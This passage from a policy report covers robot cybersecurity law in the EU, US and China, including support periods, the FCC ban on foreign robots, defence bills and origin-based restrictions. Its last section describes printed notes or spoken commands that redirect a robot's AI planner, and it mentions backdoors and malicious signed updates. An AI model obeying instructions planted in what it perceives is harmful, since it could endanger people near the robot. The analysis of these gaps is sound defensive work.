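The maker also has to provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If buyers can expect to use a robot for more than five years, the support period has to be longer too. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. A maker that builds on an ageing ROS 2 release will have to upgrade the software during the support period or maintain it alone.

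The Act requires repairs "without delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. SharkNinja's 141 days would be hard to defend, since the repair needed no new firmware, but a regulator would have to decide. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act lets most makers assess their own products but requires stricter procedures for certain categories, such as smart locks and home security cameras. It does not list humanoids as a category, so a maker can probably certify one without an outside laboratory, unless the robot's core function places it in a listed category.

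### Safety functions under the Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. The only amendment in its consolidated text of May 2026 concerns supplies during emergencies and doesn't change the security requirements.

The regulation deals with attacks that could injure someone. Under the heading "Protection against corruption", it requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on, protect them from accidental and deliberate changes, and make the machine record any intervention in them. Separately, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

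For a humanoid, this would include someone lowering the minimum distance in a safety filter from 0.5 to 0.1 metres. The regulation doesn't require a separate safety controller, but a maker that keeps its safety limits on an ordinary Linux computer would have trouble showing that those limits are adequately protected from an intruder with root access.

The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and those specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. An ordinary Go2 is still covered when a police force buys it, because Unitree didn't design it specially for the police. The standard education version of the G1 probably doesn't qualify for the laboratory exclusion either, since many kinds of customer can buy it.

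Household appliances are also outside the regulation if they fall under the EU's rules for radio or low-voltage equipment. That probably excludes a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance. If it does, the rule on corruption won't protect the people living with it.

### The rules for radios and for AI

A supplement to the EU's Radio Equipment Directive has imposed security duties on makers of internet-connected radio equipment since 1 August 2025. A robot with Wi-Fi must not harm the network or misuse its resources, and it must have privacy safeguards if it processes personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act will regulate the same matters in more detail from December 2027.

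The EU's AI Act affects a robot mainly when a trained model performs a safety function. In the 2024 text, such a model is "high-risk" if product law also requires an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A model that stops the robot's arm when it detects a person might count as high-risk, although makers could argue that a model that no longer learns after sale doesn't evolve. A planner that only chooses which box to carry probably wouldn't count.

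These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, and in 2026 lawmakers also negotiated how far the AI Act should apply to machinery. Makers should therefore check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

### One imported humanoid, three arrival dates

If a Chinese company makes a humanoid and a German importer sells it to a firm that runs shopping centres, the Chinese company has most of the duties. It has to assess the risks, design the protections, write the technical documents, attach the CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), report exploited flaws and supply updates.

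The importer has to check that the maker has done the assessment and supplied the documents, and it has to add its own name and address. It must not sell a robot that it has reason to believe breaks the rules. If it learns of a flaw, it has to tell the maker. An importer that sells the humanoid under its own brand takes on the maker's duties as well.

The shopping-centre firm normally has none of these duties. But the Machinery Regulation treats the firm as the manufacturer of the changed machine if it changes the robot in a way the maker didn't plan and this creates a new hazard that calls for extra guards or stability measures. This includes digital changes, so the firm could take on the manufacturer's duties by installing a different walking model.

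The dates apply to each robot separately, not to the model. What matters is when someone first supplies that unit for distribution or use in the EU:

| First supplied in the EU | Radio security rules | Reporting of exploited flaws | Machinery Regulation | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Yes | Yes, since 11 September 2026 | No, the older directive applies | No |
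| February 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| January 2028 | Yes, unless the EU has withdrawn them as duplicates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If attackers exploit a flaw in the first two robots in 2028, the maker has to report it, but the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't oblige the maker to fix it. Other safety law may still force a recall if the robot is dangerous. The older robots may also get a fix if they run the same firmware as the newer ones, because the maker will have to fix the flaw in those.

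An older robot comes under the full Act if somebody substantially modifies it after 11 December 2027. An update that gives the robot a new purpose, such as lifting patients instead of greeting people, would probably count as a substantial modification, but an ordinary security fix doesn't. Makers may therefore prefer not to add new capabilities to old robots, which would also limit the ways to attack them.

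### Which standards are voluntary?

The standards below are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In the EU, however, a maker that follows a standard officially recognised under a law can presume that its product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the maker has to show for itself that the product meets them.

| Standard | What it covers | Position at the end of 2026 |
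|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Safety of industrial robots and the work cells around them | Revised in 2025, with new provisions on cybersecurity |
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial robots that must actively balance | In development |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | In use |
| EN 18031 | Security of internet-connected radio equipment | Recognised under the radio rules, with restrictions |

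The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity to the main safety standard for factory robots, but only where an attack could affect safety. It would usually not cover the theft of a video stream. The standard covers security in much less detail than IEC 62443, so a maker can use ISO 10218 to decide which safety functions an attacker must not reach, and IEC 62443 to design the logins, signed updates and development process that protect them.

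ISO 10218 doesn't suit most humanoids sold today, because it covers industrial use and many humanoids work in entertainment, education and shops. It also doesn't specify how to stop a robot that falls without power, which is why ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. Makers can't certify a walking humanoid to that standard until it is finished, so buyers have reason to doubt any brochure that suggests a robot is already certified to it.

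A certificate needs careful reading because the standard behind it may have restrictions. Under the restrictions on EN 18031, for example, a maker that lets users go without a password can't rely on the standard alone to prove that its product meets the radio rules.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

The US has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Its main measure came on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk (FCC, 2026). Listed equipment can't get the FCC authorisation that nearly every product with a radio needs before sale.

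The notice cites dependence on foreign supply chains and the risk that hostile actors could spy on Americans through robots or "remotely commandeer the robots". The ban extends well beyond humanoids, to products such as robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). It applies whatever the maker's nationality, so an American company that builds its robots abroad also needs an exemption.

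Owners may keep using their robots, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier. Federal purchases are unaffected. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the FCC as saying that approved robots may receive software updates, including security fixes, until at least 1 January 2029. A robot bought in 2026 could easily still be in use after that date.

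Only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can exempt a robot. According to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an applicant has to commit to a plan for moving production to the US, so a foreign maker can't get an exemption through good security alone. The measure doesn't require American-made robots to pass a security test.

The ban can also hinder hardware fixes. Changing the hardware of an approved robot requires a waiver, and the FCC granted the first one in October 2026. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received it for foreign-made factory robots. Unitree has said it can encrypt the G1's remote control only in its next generation of hardware. Without an exemption or a waiver, American shops could keep selling an approved model with unencrypted remote control but could not sell a new model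 that fixes the flaw.

### Bills aimed at Chinese robots

Congress has been working on narrower measures. The House passed its annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). Section 163 would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to designated foreign adversaries, including China, Russia and Iran (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). It would not affect commercial sales. The House and Senate had yet to agree on a final text in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

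The *GUARD Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 3 June, would apply to the commercial market. It would give national security agencies a year to decide whether humanoids and robot dogs from "countries of concern" pose an unacceptable risk. If the agencies missed the deadline, the FCC would have to list all of these robots. If one agency cleared a robot, every other national security agency would have to review that decision, so the procedure favours a ban.

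The bill would cover companies based in a country of concern, their subsidiaries and joint-venture partners, and companies with a technology licensing agreement with one of them. A European maker that licensed its walking software from a Chinese company could be affected. But the bill covers only robots that move on two or four limbs, so it would not apply to AGIBOT's wheeled G2.

The FCC's ban now covers more countries and more kinds of robot than the bill would. The bill could still matter, because the national security agencies could reverse the finding behind the FCC's listing more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

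### China's rules and planned standards

Beijing accused the US of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). China's approach combines industrial planning with general laws. In February 2026, a standards committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoids and other robots with learned controllers. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for standards, so it doesn't require makers to add any particular protection. Chinese standards are binding only when the government issues them as mandatory, and many are recommendations.

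China's general laws are binding. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires a legal basis, such as consent, for collecting people's data. Since September 2021, makers of networked products have also had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. This duty is broader than the EU's because it includes flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

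The Chinese rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. This gives makers time to fix flaws, but it also means that the Chinese government can learn of a flaw months before the robot's foreign owners do, which strengthens the American case for restrictions.

### Should the rules depend on where a robot comes from?

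Supporters of restricting robots by country of origin worry about what a maker could do deliberately. The House Select Committee on China's *GUARD Act Endorsements* warns of backdoors that someone could use for espionage or remote disruption. The evidence for deliberate backdoors in robots is weak, since researchers have not shown that Unitree intended the Go1's tunnel or the G1's telemetry for surveillance.

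The argument for restricting makers doesn't depend on a backdoor existing today, because a maker's government could order a malicious update with a valid signature after a laboratory has tested the humanoid and found nothing wrong. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. A restriction on the maker can rule out a malicious update of this kind, which no product test can do.

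Another reason to restrict Chinese robots now is that replacing a few thousand is much easier than replacing millions. Michael Robbins, who heads AUVSI, an American trade group for drones and robots, told a House hearing that the market for humanoids and robot dogs was still new and that China was repeating its drone strategy, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). But AUVSI represents companies that compete with Chinese makers, so it also has a commercial interest in a ban.

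Supporters of equal rules argue that changing where a robot is made doesn't fix the flaws researchers have found, such as a control interface without a login. UniPwn let in anyone within Bluetooth range, whatever their country, and the open network in the Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, also let in people from any country. Equal rules also give foreign makers a reason to improve, since they can enter the market only with secure robots. The FCC's ban, by contrast, applies to a well-protected humanoid from South Korea just as it does to a badly protected one from anywhere else abroad.

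Equal requirements would prevent more of the known flaws than restrictions would, so they make sense for every robot. But they give little protection from a maker that turns against its customers, which restrictions address better. That threat matters most at military bases, power stations and similar sites, so it supports a restriction limited to those places, like Section 163, more directly than a ban that also covers robot lawn mowers.

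Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, authorities judging a product's risk may consider non-technical factors, such as a foreign government's influence over the supplier. In January 2026, the European Commission also proposed a way to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors.

### Attacks that break no rule

A printed note that redirects a robot's planner is hard to classify under these laws. The attacker has not gained unauthorised access or altered any data, because the camera has accurately recorded a real piece of paper. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require security appropriate to the risks, and the clause on malicious attempts in the EU's Machinery Regulation could cover a note that makes a robot dangerous.

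The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring protection against attacks on a robot's AI. Its 2024 text requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. But it defines high risk through safety functions, and the planner that reads written instructions around the robot usually isn't a safety function. A robot's emergency stop could therefore be well protected while its planner still obeys a sign written by a stranger.

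None of these laws specifies how many malicious notes, patches or spoken commands a maker must test a robot against, or what failure rate is acceptable. A maker could run 30 trials or 3,000 and call either a risk assessment. The laws also don't require makers to run new trials each time they retrain a model.

Military robots have the largest exemption. The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act both exclude robots that their makers developed exclusively for defence or national security. The cybersecurity of a robot dog like the Vision 60 may therefore depend on what the buyer writes into the contract.
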